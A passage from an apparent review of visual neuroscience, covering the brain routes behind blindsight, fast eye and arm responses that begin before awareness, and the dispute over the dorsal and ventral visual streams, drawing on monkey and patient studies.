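This method needed two viruses. The first, injected into the pulvinar, entered the ends of incoming fibres and travelled back to the cells they came from. It carried an inactive gene for a toxin that stops a nerve cell from passing on its signals. The second, injected into the colliculus, supplied a protein that could activate the gene in the presence of the antibiotic doxycycline. Only cells in the colliculus with fibres running to the pulvinar received both viruses, so only they could make the toxin. The researchers could then block the connection by giving the monkeys doxycycline by mouth.

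After about ten days on the drug, both monkeys' eye movements started later and landed further from some targets in the affected field. The effect was moderate and did not appear at every position tested. Kinoshita and colleagues could not measure how many cells the toxin had disabled, because its fluorescent marker was too faint to be reliable. A partial block or a second route that was still working could explain the moderate effect.

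It is also unlikely that the monkeys had merely lost some control over their eyes, because earlier work on monkeys with an intact V1 found that damage to the pulvinar does not impair the start, timing or size of eye movements. The pulvinar seems to have become important because it was supplying visual information that the monkeys could not get through V1.

The size of the injury may explain why the two teams reached different answers. In Schmid and colleagues' monkeys, much of V1 was intact, so much of the LGN had probably survived too. Kinoshita and colleagues examined the LGN in their two animals and a third with a similar injury, and found only 18 to 34% as many koniocellular cells as on the healthy side. Their surgery had also removed white matter, the tissue containing the brain's long fibres, and may have cut some of the fibres running from the LGN to MT. With so little of the LGN route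 left, an animal might well come to rely on the pulvinar. Kinoshita and colleagues argue that such injuries are closer to those of patients like G.Y., who often have extensive damage below the surface of V1.

The LGN does not always shrink so much. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* reports LGN volumes of 47.0 and 48.5 cubic millimetres on the two sides of the affected monkey's brain, compared with averages of about 50 and 51.5 in healthy monkeys. The available routes may therefore vary between individuals.

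Differences between the tasks may also contribute to the disagreement, but they cannot fully explain it, because both teams tested eye movements to spots. Schmid and colleagues also used a moving pattern, which suits MT, for their scans, whereas Kinoshita and colleagues measured only eye movements to small, still spots. Kinoshita and colleagues propose silencing the LGN and the pulvinar in turn in the same animals, which would show whether blindsight needs both.

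### Evidence from patients

Researchers cannot inject drugs into these relays in patients, so they look for differences between the brains of people who have blindsight and those who do not. One method, diffusion imaging, measures how water moves in the brain. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so software can use these measurements to reconstruct the main fibre tracts.

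Ajina, Pestilli and colleagues (2015), in *Human blindsight is mediated by an intact geniculo-extrastriate pathway*, applied the method to 17 people who had suffered V1 damage as adults and nine healthy people of similar age. They reconstructed the tract between the LGN and hMT+, the human motion region that includes MT. The tract was comparable to that of healthy people in patients with blindsight, but impaired in patients without it. Two other candidate tracts did not show this pattern. In the paper's published reviews, a referee objected to words such as "crucial" and "necessary". The team toned them down and added that a pathway they had not examined might be responsible.

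A tract can be intact without carrying useful signals, so *Blindsight relies on a functional connection between hMT+ and the lateral geniculate* (Ajina and Bridge, 2018) used brain scans to measure activity in 14 patients with V1 damage on one side while they were shown moving patterns. In patients with blindsight, hMT+ responded to the patterns, and the response varied with the patterns' speed. These patients also had an intact functional connection between hMT+ and the LGN, meaning that activity in the two places was statistically linked. Patients without blindsight lacked this connection, but the two groups showed no such difference in the connection between hMT+ and the pulvinar.

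Willis and colleagues studied the location of the damage in 39 patients. Several researchers independently outlined each patient's injury on a brain scan, and the team compared the outlines with the patient's scores on the detection tests described earlier. The amount of damage to V1 did not predict any of the scores, which is not very surprising because every patient was tested in a part of the visual field that was already blind.

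Damage to hMT+ mattered much more. None of the eight patients with such damage showed residual vision for moving dots or for faces and scenes. Only two of them did well with the drifting stripes, and their damage to the area was fairly small (2% and 20%). But seven other patients performed at chance with an undamaged hMT+, so an intact hMT+ is not enough for residual vision.

The researchers compared injuries point by point across the brain to find what else these patients might lack. Poor detection of the stripes was most closely associated with damage to one side of the optic radiation, the broad band of fibres running from the LGN to the visual cortex. This region was close to hMT+ and partly overlapped the LGN tract the group had mapped in healthy brain tissue. However, it was not in the centre of that tract, and other large fibre bundles pass through the same place.

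All three studies favour a connection between the LGN and hMT+, but they are not independent, because they come from overlapping teams in Oxford and 17 of the 39 patients had already contributed data to the group's earlier scanning work. Willis and colleagues also cite a study that pointed to the pulvinar. In that study, researchers took the injuries of blindsight patients described in the literature and worked out which brain regions the damaged areas would normally be connected to. The only significant predictor of blindsight was a connection with part of the pulvinar. Willis and colleagues note that the original tests of blindsight varied widely and that this indirect method might miss differences in the LGN.

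Sungkarat and colleagues found a different pattern in patients who consciously noticed movement. Patients with better motion perception tended to have a denser connection between the LGN and MT in the undamaged half of the brain, with a correlation of about 0.6. On the damaged side, the density of this connection had almost no relationship with motion perception. This is hard to interpret as a simple bypass, because the LGN on the undamaged side receives signals from the seeing half of the visual field, so signals from the blind half would have to cross over from the other hemisphere. The researchers found an extensive network of fibres linking the visual areas of the two hemispheres, but their scans could not show what those fibres were carrying.

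The human evidence for the colliculus comes mostly from hemispherectomy, an operation that removes or disconnects one half of the cerebral cortex, usually to stop severe epilepsy. Patients can lose V1 and every other visual area on that side, including MT, yet some still show blindsight. Sungkarat and colleagues describe this as evidence for a subcortical route. In an fMRI study cited by Kinoshita and colleagues, Leh and colleagues attributed blindsight in such patients to a pathway through the colliculus that does not use the eye's short-wavelength (blue-sensitive) cones.

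These cases show that some kinds of blindsight do not require MT on the damaged side. The cortex may still be necessary, because the patients have a healthy hemisphere that signals from the colliculus could reach. They also have a normal half of the visual field next to the blind one, so stray light is a greater concern than for someone like T.N.

### The colliculus in an intact brain

The monkeys with blindsight had all lost part of V1 long before anyone silenced their LGN or pulvinar. Those experiments therefore cannot show whether the colliculus works as an independent visual system in a healthy brain. Katz and colleagues tested this in two awake macaques with an intact V1.

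The researchers lowered a probe with 32 recording contacts into the colliculus and measured how individual cells responded to pictures. They then injected muscimol into the LGN on the same side, waited about 20 minutes and recorded from the same cells again. The 98% drop described earlier came from eight such sessions, in which the response fell significantly in all 115 cells. Fifteen still responded, on average at less than a tenth of their former strength. Either a weak signal from the retina or an incomplete block of the LGN could explain these remaining responses.

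The best evidence that the block had not simply disabled the colliculus came from 25 cells that normally fire both when a picture appears and just before an eye movement. With the LGN silenced, these cells' average response to pictures fell from 22.8 to 0.3 spikes per second, but their bursts before eye movements did not change. A strong movement signal might still get through where a weak visual one would not, so this check rules out a general shutdown more convincingly than a small loss of sensitivity.

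The colliculus on the other side of the brain could have caused such a loss. In an older account known as the Sprague effect, the two colliculi inhibit each other, and input from the cortex normally keeps them in balance. Silencing the LGN on one side might upset this balance and let the opposite colliculus suppress signals still arriving from the retina. If so, silencing that colliculus too should restore the responses. The researchers did this in two sessions with one monkey, recording from 31 cells, and the responses did not return.

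Another concern was that the researchers might have recorded in the wrong place. Fibres from the retina end mainly in a thin zone near the top of the colliculus, so a few active cells there could be lost in an average across all depths. The researchers had left the highest contacts of the probe just above the surface so that the contacts below would sample this whole zone. The responses disappeared at every depth. Repeated recordings had not destroyed the retinal fibres either. In a later study, a virus that travels backwards along nerve fibres from the colliculus labelled many retinal cells in one of the same monkeys.

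Katz and colleagues could also have missed a direct signal because of the pictures they chose, so they added moving, flickering and looming patterns. The moving and flickering patterns used the same black and white dots as a still one, so only the motion or flicker could have made a difference. The looming pattern was a disc that expanded as if it were approaching. None of the added patterns produced a response after the injection.

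The LGN has no known direct connection to the colliculus in primates, so its signals must arrive through other areas. To test whether V1 was the main one, the researchers silenced parts of it in five sessions with one of the monkeys. The effect depended on how much of the picture fell within the resulting blind patch. The colliculus's response dropped by 95% in one session where the whole picture fell inside, by 78% in another with partial overlap, and by a statistically insignificant 11% with very little overlap. This is good evidence that V1 supplies the colliculus with most of its visual input, although only one session tested complete overlap. Here too, moving patterns evoked no stronger a response than still ones, so there was no sign of a signal reaching the colliculus from the LGN through MT.

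These results conflict with earlier work by Peter Schiller and colleagues in anaesthetised monkeys. When they blocked the LGN's magnocellular layers, which contain its largest cells, most of the colliculus stopped responding to visual stimuli, but the uppermost zone still responded. Katz and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference: anaesthesia changes how cells in the colliculus respond, the two teams used different stimuli, and Schiller's single movable electrode may have been better at finding activity in a very thin layer. A direct signal from the retina may therefore make some cells fire under certain conditions, but it would still fall far short of the strong, independent visual input that many theories assume.

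Those theories, which include explanations of very fast eye movements and of rapid reactions to threats and faces, often treat the colliculus as a shortcut that gets visual signals to the rest of the brain before V1 has processed them. Katz and colleagues found that the colliculus began to respond about 30 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and that even this early activity vanished when they silenced the LGN. A fast response in the colliculus is therefore not evidence that the signal bypassed V1.

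It is still unclear what the direct fibres normally do. Katz and colleagues suggest that the fibres may adjust the timing or strength of the colliculus's response to signals from V1, or help the colliculus select one target over another. Neither effect would appear once the signals from V1 were lost. The fibres may also help form the colliculus's map of visual space during development.

### Hours, weeks and years without V1

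If the direct route is almost inactive in a healthy brain, blindsight may depend on changes that follow the injury. One way to test this is to compare sudden and lasting losses of V1.

Researchers can briefly disrupt V1 in healthy people with transcranial magnetic stimulation, which uses a coil at the back of the head to deliver a magnetic pulse to the visual cortex. If the pulse comes about a tenth of a second after a small image appears, the person often does not see the image. Boyer, Harrison and Ro used this method in 2005 to hide bars and coloured discs from volunteers. When the volunteers had seen nothing, they still guessed the bars' orientation or the discs' colour correctly more often than chance. A year earlier, Ro and colleagues had found that a spot hidden in the same way could delay an eye movement towards a visible target.

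The brain has no time to reorganise during such an experiment, so any bypass the experiment reveals must always be available. But the timing of the pulse makes it doubtful that these findings show a bypass at all. A tenth of a second is long enough for the first signals from the image to pass through V1 and reach other areas, including the colliculus. The pulse may prevent conscious sight by disrupting later activity in V1 while leaving those first signals intact. Silencing V1 with muscimol before the image appears is a much better test of whether signals can go around it.

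In *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque*, Sepe, Panormita and colleagues (2026) tested two monkeys three to four weeks after removing part of V1 on one side, a stage between momentary and long-standing loss. Small white targets appeared at 81 positions, up to 35 degrees from the centre of gaze. In one version of the task, the central spot stayed on and the monkeys had no warning of when a target would appear. In the other, the spot vanished as the target appeared, which signalled when to look but not where.

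Without the warning, the monkeys usually kept looking at the centre when a target appeared in the blind region. With the warning, the median rate of missed targets at blind positions where the monkeys had never responded correctly fell from 89% to 38% in one monkey and from 91% to 51% in the other. But most of the new eye movements went in the wrong direction, and correct responses stayed close to zero in both animals. In monkeys with older injuries, by contrast, the same kind of warning turns many misses into accurate eye movements.

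Some of the new movements may not have been responses to the target. After the injury, both monkeys looked away from the centre more often even when there was no target, and tended to look towards the edge of the blind region. They may have been searching for targets they had learned they could miss. The task with the warning included no trials without a target, so the researchers could not measure how much of this searching that task caused. They favour an explanation in which some signals bypass V1 from early on, but accurate eye movements need weeks or months of further change.

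The other monkey experiments fit this sequence reasonably well. Soon after an injection into the LGN, Katz and colleagues' monkeys missed 90% of targets in the affected region. Two months after a large V1 injury, Kinoshita and colleagues' monkeys could find about 90% of high-contrast targets. The animals, injuries and tasks differed between the studies, and practice may account for part of the improvement. Katz and colleagues propose recording from the colliculus repeatedly after V1 damage to see how its visual responses change as the animal's performance improves.

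The pulvinar may change, as well as the inputs to the colliculus. Kinoshita and colleagues cite earlier evidence that pulvinar cells normally driven by V1 may begin to respond to the colliculus more than three weeks after V1 is lost. This would help explain why the pulvinar mattered so much in their animals, which had lived without most of V1 for years.

Changes in the cortex may happen sooner. Schmid, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Visually Driven Activation in Macaque Areas V2 and V3*, note that cooling V1 stops more than 95% of cells in the neighbouring areas V2 and V3 from firing. Yet when they scanned monkeys with fMRI between one and 22 months after permanent V1 damage, both areas still responded to visual stimuli at about 30% of their earlier strength, with no systematic change from the first month onwards. Either most of the recovery happened within a month, or the two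 methods measured different things. The cooling experiments counted the spikes of individual cells, while fMRI measures blood flow, which can rise when a cell receives signals too weak to make it fire.

The clearest sign of reorganisation in a person comes from G.Y., who was injured as a child. Diffusion imaging showed a connection between the LGN on one side of his brain and MT on the other, as well as fibres linking the two MT areas, according to *Plasticity of Visual Pathways and Function in the Developing Brain*. Healthy people scanned for comparison had neither. These connections may help explain why he performed so well, but they make him a poor guide to patients injured as adults, whose brains are less able to form new connections.

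Sepe and colleagues cite a study of people in the first months after a stroke who could still judge motion and detect contrast in parts of the visual field that tested as blind. Patients with older strokes had largely lost these abilities if they had not trained them. Training also worked faster when it began early. Some routes around V1 may therefore work soon after an injury and then deteriorate, perhaps as cells in the LGN die, while others become stronger with use.

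## Fast movements that begin before awareness

People with an intact V1 can also start a movement before they could say what prompted it. Most of the evidence compares the timing of a response in the eyes, muscles or hand, which researchers can measure to within a few milliseconds, with a much rougher estimate of when, or whether, the person noticed anything.

### Express eye movements

When a target appears to one side, the eyes usually start moving towards it 150 to 350 milliseconds (ms) later. Some of these movements, called express saccades, start much sooner, after 80 to 120 ms in people and 70 to 100 ms in monkeys, according to *Cervical Dystonia*, which reviews how the colliculus moves the eyes and head. *Express saccades in distinct populations* (Knox, Wolohan and Helmy, 2017) describes such delays as close to the minimum time signals need to travel from the retina to the eye muscles.

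*Temporal Stability and the Effects of Training on Saccade Latency* explains the difference using recordings from monkeys. Before an ordinary saccade, cells in the colliculus fire one burst when the target appears and a later burst that starts the movement. Other cells in the brainstem hold the eyes still until the output of the colliculus reaches a threshold. If the colliculus is already very active when the target appears, the first burst alone can cross that threshold, and the eyes move without a separate motor burst.

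Anything that prepares the eyes to move makes express saccades more likely. *Modeling saccade reaction time in marmosets* notes that they are frequent when the viewer's gaze or attention is released 200 ms before the target appears, and almost disappear when it is still engaged. People vary a great deal, though. In *Performance Deficits in a Voluntary Saccade Task in Chinese "Express Saccade Makers"*, 77 participants did a saccade task in which the central point stayed on, which should have made express saccades rare. For 17 of them, more than 30% of saccades were still express saccades.

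*Frontal Eye Field Inactivation Reduces Saccade Preparation in the Superior Colliculus* reports that two monkeys made fewer express saccades when researchers cooled the frontal eye field, a cortical area that helps control gaze. The monkeys still made some, so this area helps prepare the superior colliculus for these movements but is not essential to them.

Activity in the colliculus is also a much better predictor than activity in V1 of when the eyes will move. Trottenberg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Much higher covariation with foveation timing by superior colliculus*, recorded from both areas in monkeys looking towards small discs. When the same disc produced a stronger visual burst in the colliculus, the eyes tended to move sooner. The strength of the response in V1 was essentially unrelated to the timing. The typical correlation in the colliculus was weak, at about −0.15, although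 some cells reached −0.6 or beyond.

The signal may still have passed through the cortex, because the colliculus's visual responses nearly vanished when Katz and colleagues silenced the LGN. An express saccade may therefore need V1 to supply the triggering signal and the colliculus to start the movement.

### Express responses in the arm

Arm muscles can respond almost as quickly as the eyes. An express visuomotor response is a brief change in muscle activity that begins less than 100 ms after a target appears, well before the hand moves. In people it starts after about 90 ms, usually between 80 and 100 ms. In *Done in 65 ms*, Cecala, Kozak and colleagues (2023) tested whether monkeys have the same response. Two macaques reached for targets on a touch screen while fine wires in the deltoid, the large muscle over the shoulder, recorded its activity.

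Each target dropped behind a barrier, disappeared for 300 ms and then came out moving on the left or the right. The monkeys could predict when it would appear but not where. The muscle became more active when the target came out on the right and less active when it came out on the left, whereas a general startle would have been the same for both sides.

This change began an average of 65 ms after the target emerged in one monkey and 64 ms in the other, with individual recordings ranging from 48 to 91 ms. The hands started to move after an average of 179 and 223 ms. When the researchers analysed only the slower half of the trials, the average reach started about 25 ms later, but the express muscle response started only about 4 ms later.

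The express response was only about a quarter to a third as strong as the muscle activity for the reach itself. Reaches tended to start earlier when the express response was stronger, so it may have helped the arm start moving slightly sooner.

A further test showed that the monkeys' goal could change the strength of the response. A red target appeared on one side, then a green one on the other 34 ms later. The monkeys had to reach for the one that matched a colour shown at the start of the trial. When green was correct, one monkey still reached for red on 50% of trials and the other on 30%. When they correctly reached for green, the express response to red was about 20% weaker than when red was the goal, but it did not start any later. The instruction seems to have weakened the response in advance, although the effect varied a lot between sessions.

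Expectation also speeds up people's movements. Fooken, Balalaie and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid eye and hand responses in an interception task*, asked 14 volunteers to use a virtual paddle to catch a falling target that could jump left or right. Both the eyes and the hand responded sooner when the target always jumped than when it jumped on only 60% of trials. The timing of the eye and hand responses was only weakly related from trial to trial, which makes it unlikely that a single trigger starts both.

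Neither experiment measured awareness. The targets were plainly visible, and nobody asked the volunteers when they first noticed a jump. An express response probably starts before a person has consciously seen the target, but the evidence for this comes from separate studies that tried to time awareness.

### Does the signal to the arm come from the colliculus?

Cecala and colleagues favour a route from the colliculus through the reticular formation, a network of cells in the brainstem, to the spinal cord. The evidence is mostly indirect. Visual bursts in the deeper layers of the colliculus come at the right time to drive express responses, and the high-contrast, coarse patterns that produce strong bursts there also produce strong express responses. Neck muscles show a similar response, which is larger when the burst in the colliculus is larger.

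Stimulation experiments show that the colliculus can quickly affect a moving limb. *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping* (Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues, 2013) describes a study in which researchers electrically stimulated the colliculus of cats just after they had started to reach. The forelimb went off course 50 to 60 ms after the stimulation, often without any movement of the eyes or head.

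Day and Brown found a different kind of evidence in a person born without the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. Each half of the cortex mainly controls the opposite arm, so if a target jumps to the left while the right arm is reaching, the visual signal arrives in the half that does not control that arm. Without a corpus callosum, the signal should take longer to reach the other half. But this person corrected the reach without extra delay, which suggests a connection below the cortex. Gaveau and colleagues caution that this connection might have developed to compensate for the missing fibres, so other people may not rely on it.

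The main rival explanation is that the signal goes through the motor cortex, which sends its own fibres to the spinal cord. To produce a muscle response at 65 ms, a macaque's motor cortex would have to respond at around 50 ms. Some recordings have found visual responses there that early. In one study, cells consistently changed their activity about 50 ms after a target jumped. In another, the motor cortex was still in a state that does not drive the muscles when express responses would begin. But that study used a different task, and the monkeys' arm muscles did not respond until at least 90 ms, so they may not have made express responses at all.

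The motor cortex takes part in last-moment changes to a reach. In *Simultaneous motor preparation and execution in a last-moment reach correction task*, Ames, Ryu and Shenoy (2019) recorded from motor areas of the cortex while targets jumped just before monkeys began to reach. One pattern of activity indicated when a monkey was about to move, whatever the direction. The hand usually set off towards the old position if this pattern appeared before the jump, and towards the new one if it appeared afterwards. The pattern predicted the initial choice with 87% accuracy in one monkey and 74% in the other. This links the cortex to the decision about where to reach. However, these reaches began about 300 ms after the signal to go, and the researchers did not measure express muscle responses.

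Silencing the colliculus while recording from the arm muscles would be a more direct test. Cecala and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had done this in monkeys with a task that produces express responses. Even a positive result would be evidence only about the path from the colliculus to the arm, because the visual signal could still reach the colliculus through V1.

### Target jumps that people do not notice

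Fast corrections to a hand movement are better evidence about awareness, because researchers have asked people what they saw. In 1986, Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc had volunteers look and point at a light that appeared to one side. On some trials, the light moved slightly nearer or further away while their eyes were jumping towards it. The apparatus hid the hand as soon as it started to move, so the volunteers could not correct the movement by watching their hand.

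Gaveau and colleagues recount that no volunteer could report the light jumping, yet the hand ended up shifted by the same amount as the light. The corrected movements took about as long as the uncorrected ones. Their speed rose and fell in one smooth curve, without the second peak that appears when a person adds a separate correcting movement.

People miss these jumps partly because the eyes are less sensitive to motion during a saccade. Chua and Enns (2005) add that vision relies on a built-in assumption that the world stays still while the eyes move. Saccades also normally fall about 10% short of their target, so the eyes usually land slightly off the light even when it hasn't moved. People do notice the jump if it is large enough.

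Prablanc and Olivier Martin found a similar result in 1992 when the target jumped sideways. The hand began to change course about 142 to 167 ms after the jump and corrected for about 90% of the displacement. Seeing the hand made little difference. Later research found fast corrections even in a patient who had lost all sense of where the limbs were and could not see the moving hand.

To make such a correction, the brain needs an estimate of the hand's position that does not come from the eyes, skin or joints. Gaveau and colleagues think it predicts the position from a copy of the commands it has sent to the muscles. It can then compare this prediction with the target's new position and adjust the movement before the hand arrives. There is a limit to how quickly this works, and in one experiment with reaches lasting only 210 ms, the hand made no correction.

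Unlike a patient with blindsight, these volunteers saw the light before and after it jumped and missed only the change in its position. Once their eyes had stopped moving, the hand could have been following a light that they saw clearly. The experiment shows that people can correct a movement without knowing that they have done so or why, but not that they can reach for something they have not consciously seen.

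Studies using backward masking, in which a second image follows the first too quickly for people to consciously perceive the first, come closer to showing this. Gaveau and colleagues cite three such studies in which the hand still adjusted automatically to the masked image. How strongly each study supports unconscious guidance depends on how thoroughly it checked that people had not consciously seen that image. Reports from a blind field raise the same difficulty.

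### A timeline from target to report

In *Temporal dissociation of motor responses and subjective awareness* (Castiello, 1991), volunteers reached for an object that sometimes moved as the hand set off. They had to correct the movement and say "Tah!" as soon as they became aware of the change. When the object moved, the hand's acceleration peaked after 107 ms, compared with 120 ms when the object stayed still, so the movement had already begun to change by then. The volunteers spoke 420 ms after the object moved, more than 300 ms after the correction had begun.

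Having to both reach and speak did not cause the delay. Volunteers corrected the movement just as early when they did not have to speak, and they spoke no sooner when they did not have to reach.

But the 420 ms includes the time needed to decide that something had happened and to produce the sound. Awareness may have come well before the report, and the experiment could not measure how long before. The result does show that the hand responded long before the person could speak about the change, but the gap between the correction and the experience could have been much less than 300 ms. Benjamin Libet's experiments on the decision to move also depend on dating an experience.

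The table compares the timing of this spoken report with movement times for people and macaques. The time for human hand corrections comes from earlier studies summarised in *Fast responses to stepping-target displacements when walking* (Zhang, Smeets and colleagues, 2020). All times are measured from the moment the target appeared or moved.

| Event | People | Macaques | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
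| Arm muscle begins an express response | 80–100 ms | about 65 ms | Cecala and colleagues |
| Express saccade begins | 80–120 ms | 70–100 ms | *Cervical Dystonia* |
| Reach begins to change after a target jumps | 100–160 ms | 87 and 106 ms in two monkeys | Zhang and colleagues for people; Ames and colleagues for macaques |
| Person says that the target has moved | 420 ms | no spoken report | Castiello |

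The times come from different tasks, so subtracting one row from another does not give the duration of a step in the brain. The macaque correction times are especially hard to compare with human times. Ames and colleagues moved the target before the hand started moving and worked out how early the jump had to come to affect the hand's initial direction. When a monkey's hand is already moving, corrections usually take 200 to 250 ms, according to Cecala and colleagues, probably because most experiments have rewarded accuracy more than speed.

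### Fast corrections that people do notice

A correction can be fast even when the person sees its cause clearly. In an experiment by Komilis, Pélisson and Prablanc, the target jumped when the hand started moving, usually after the eyes had reached it. People noticed these jumps but still corrected 88 to 100% of the error, and the movement took only about 25 ms longer. When the jump came later, as the hand reached its top speed, they could correct only 20 to 40%.

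The same is true of walking. Zhang and colleagues projected stepping stones onto a treadmill and occasionally shifted one sideways by 2.5 cm while the foot was in the air. The 20 participants had shown that they could detect such small shifts on a video, and they knew that some would occur. Their leg muscles responded after about 123 ms and the foot changed course after about 155 ms, compensating for about 80% of the shift.

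Deliberate corrections can start just as early. Gaveau and colleagues describe an experiment in which practised volunteers intentionally redirected their hands, and their muscle activity changed after only 110 ms. Deliberate corrections tend to be less smooth than automatic ones and to lengthen the movement, so smoothness and duration distinguish the two better than starting time does. A short delay alone therefore cannot show that a movement was unconscious or even unintended. The movement might begin a moment before the person becomes aware of its cause, whereas in blindsight the patient may never report the cause.

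### When the hand disobeys

To find out how far people can control these corrections, Brian Day and Ian Lyon told volunteers to move in the opposite direction whenever a target jumped. The hand still began to follow the target about 125 ms after the jump, and it turned in the intended direction only after about 200 ms.

In 2000, Laure Pisella and colleagues gave people a simpler instruction. Volunteers pointed at a green dot on a touch screen, and on one trial in five the dot jumped sideways as the finger started moving. One group had to follow the dot, while the other had to stop moving immediately and so had no reason to work out where it had gone.

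People told to stop when the dot jumped still touched its new position on 9% of those trials. They knew they had made a mistake and were frustrated. These errors occurred mainly in movements lasting 200 to 300 ms. In movements of 200 to 240 ms, people told to stop followed the dot about as often as people told to follow it. In slightly longer movements, the instruction began to make a difference.

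Carelessness would have produced errors in slow movements too, and in another version of the test, in which a green and a red dot swapped colours and the volunteers again had to stop. In that version they never followed the green dot to its new place. Other volunteers, who had to follow it, could do so only slowly. The automatic correction seems to depend on a target's position, not on what the target means for the task.

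The researchers then tested I.G., a 29-year-old woman with damage to the posterior parietal cortex on both sides. She could see the dot jump and say which way it had gone, and she could stop her hand about as quickly as healthy people. She never followed the dot by mistake when told to stop, and even when told to follow it, she made hardly any fast corrections and relied on slow ones. She said stopping was easier because to change direction she first had to work out where the dot had gone.

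A patient with frontal lobe damage showed the opposite problem in a preliminary test. She followed the dot on every trial, although throughout the test she could repeat the instruction to stop. Pisella and colleagues suggest that the frontal cortex normally restrains the automatic correction but needs time to do so.

I.G.'s damage was too extensive to show exactly which part of the cortex matters. Michel Desmurget and colleagues had found more specific evidence a year earlier by applying a magnetic pulse over the parietal cortex of healthy people as they began to point. The pulse disrupted corrections when the target jumped, but only for the arm opposite the stimulated side. It did not affect pointing at targets that stayed still.

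These corrections are automatic, and when the target jumps slightly during a saccade, people do not know they are making them. But the corrections depend on the cortex. Day and Brown's result suggests that subcortical structures may contribute, but their contribution was not enough to give I.G. normal fast corrections. So showing that an action is unconscious does not show that the visual processing behind it is subcortical.

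### Milner and Goodale's two streams

David Milner and Goodale proposed in 1992 that the cortex processes visual information in two ways. The ventral stream runs from V1 towards the lower part of the temporal lobe and supports conscious perception. The dorsal stream runs from V1 to the posterior parietal cortex and guides actions such as reaching and grasping. Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin had already described the two streams in 1982, but they thought one identified objects and the other located them. Milner and Goodale argued that both streams process size, shape and position, but for different purposes.

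To grasp a cup, the brain needs information about the cup's actual size and its current position relative to the hand. This information quickly becomes useless if the person or the cup moves. To recognise the cup later, the brain needs information that stays the same from another viewpoint, such as the cup's shape and its size compared with other objects. On this theory, one set of calculations cannot serve both purposes well, and the calculations that guide the hand do not need to produce any experience.

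The theory is a version of the dual-process account, but it places both processes in the cortex. Milner and Goodale could still explain blindsight by proposing that the dorsal stream continues to receive signals through routes that bypass V1. The parietal cortex could then help guide a patient's hand to a target even though the ventral stream, which depends more on V1, no longer produces conscious sight.

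Their main evidence came from D.F., the patient who had severe difficulty recognising shapes. Carbon monoxide poisoning in 1988, when she was 34, damaged the ventral stream on both sides of her brain but spared most of V1. She could still see colours and fine surface textures, but could not recognise objects from their outlines or say whether a line was vertical or horizontal.

Goodale, Milner and colleagues tested her in 1991 with a slot that they could turn to different angles. In one task, she held a card and tried to match the slot's angle without reaching towards it. The angles she chose had little relation to the slot's. In the other task, she reached out and put the card through the slot. She did this almost as well as healthy people and began turning the card correctly as soon as her hand started moving, so she was not finding the angle by bumping against the edges.

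Both tasks used the hand, so trouble finding words cannot explain the difference. Similarly, D.F. could not indicate the width of rectangular blocks with her finger and thumb, but when she reached to pick one up, her grip opened wider for wider blocks.

I.G. had roughly the opposite problem. She perceived the target's position well, but her automatic guidance of the hand was poor. The contrast between the two patients seems to support separate systems, though not neatly, because I.G. could point accurately at a stationary target when she looked straight at it. Pisella and colleagues concluded that her main deficit was in correcting movements as they happened, which is much narrower than a general loss of vision for action.

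### Did D.F. rely on touch?

In 2006 Thomas Schenk questioned whether D.F.'s results divide action from perception, arguing that her tasks had differed in another way. Many judgements of shape require comparing the positions of things with each other, whereas reaching requires a position relative to one's own body. In tasks Schenk designed to separate these factors, D.F. did well when she could use positions relative to her own body, even in a perceptual judgement, and poorly when she had to use relations between objects, even in a movement. Milner and Goodale replied that she might have solved the perceptual task by imagining a movement and judging from that.

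Schenk objected in 2012 that touch might explain D.F.'s accurate grip. When she picks up a block, she feels whether she opened her fingers by the right amount and can adjust her next grasp. She gets no such correction when she makes a purely visual judgement. Schenk showed her objects in a mirror, so that the real object she reached for could be present or absent behind it. When there was nothing to touch, her grip no longer matched the object's visible size and was no better than her perceptual judgements.

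Milner, Tzvi Ganel and Goodale replied that closing the fingers on empty space is a pretend grasp. They argued that pretend grasps depend on conscious perception, which D.F. lacked for shape. A 1994 experiment had already given this some support. D.F. had to wait two seconds after an object disappeared, then show how she would have picked it up. Her grip no longer varied with the object's width, although healthy people's still did.

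In 2014, Robert Whitwell, Milner, Goodale and colleagues tested the touch explanation more directly. They again used a mirror, but this time D.F. always found an object behind it. The visible width changed from trial to trial while the width she felt stayed the same, so touch could not teach her how far to open her fingers. Her grip still followed the visible width, within the range seen in healthy people. Touching the object did not improve her perceptual judgements either.

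This is strong evidence that D.F. used vision to set her grip. Schenk's finding still changed the theory, because Whitwell and colleagues concluded that the dorsal stream needs some physical contact at the end of a grasp to work normally. In 2012, Marc Himmelbach and colleagues compared D.F.'s earlier results with those of a new group of healthy people and found that some of her visually guided movements were not normal. The gap between her actions and judgements was therefore smaller than the first reports had suggested.

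### Illusions and grasping

Researchers could use visual illusions to test the theory in people without brain damage. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc surrounded by small circles looks larger than an identical disc surrounded by large ones. If the brain uses separate calculations for conscious perception and for guiding the hand, the illusion might change how large the disc looks without changing how far people open their fingers to pick it up.

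Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale tested this in 1995 with thin plastic discs laid on a pair of such displays. Volunteers decided whether the two discs looked the same size and picked one up, while a camera measured the widest opening between finger and thumb. The illusion clearly affected their judgments but had much less effect on their grip, which mostly followed the disc's actual size.

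Volker Franz and colleagues objected in 2000 that the two tasks were not equivalent. People made the judgement by comparing two discs, one made to look larger and the other smaller, but they needed the size of only one disc to pick it up. Franz and colleagues found that comparing two displays directly produces a larger illusion than the sum of the effects of each display measured alone. When they used one disc at a time for both tasks, the illusion affected grip and judgement by similar amounts.

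Goodale and colleagues also suggested that the fingers might treat the surrounding circles as obstacles and adjust their opening to avoid them, which could look like an effect of the illusion on grip. Karl Kopiske, Franz, Schenk and colleagues tested this explanation in 2016 with 144 participants in four laboratories. They found that the illusion did affect grasping and that avoiding obstacles could not explain the effect. The argument about the right comparison continued, with Whitwell and Goodale defending tests that use two displays at once.

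A later experiment, published by Ganel, Michal Tanzer and Goodale in 2008, avoids part of this argument. It used the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines make one of two objects look longer, with pairs in which the object that looked longer was actually slightly shorter. When the illusion fooled the volunteers, their fingers still opened wider for the object that was really longer. A simple difference in the strength of the illusion would not reverse the order of the two objects like this.

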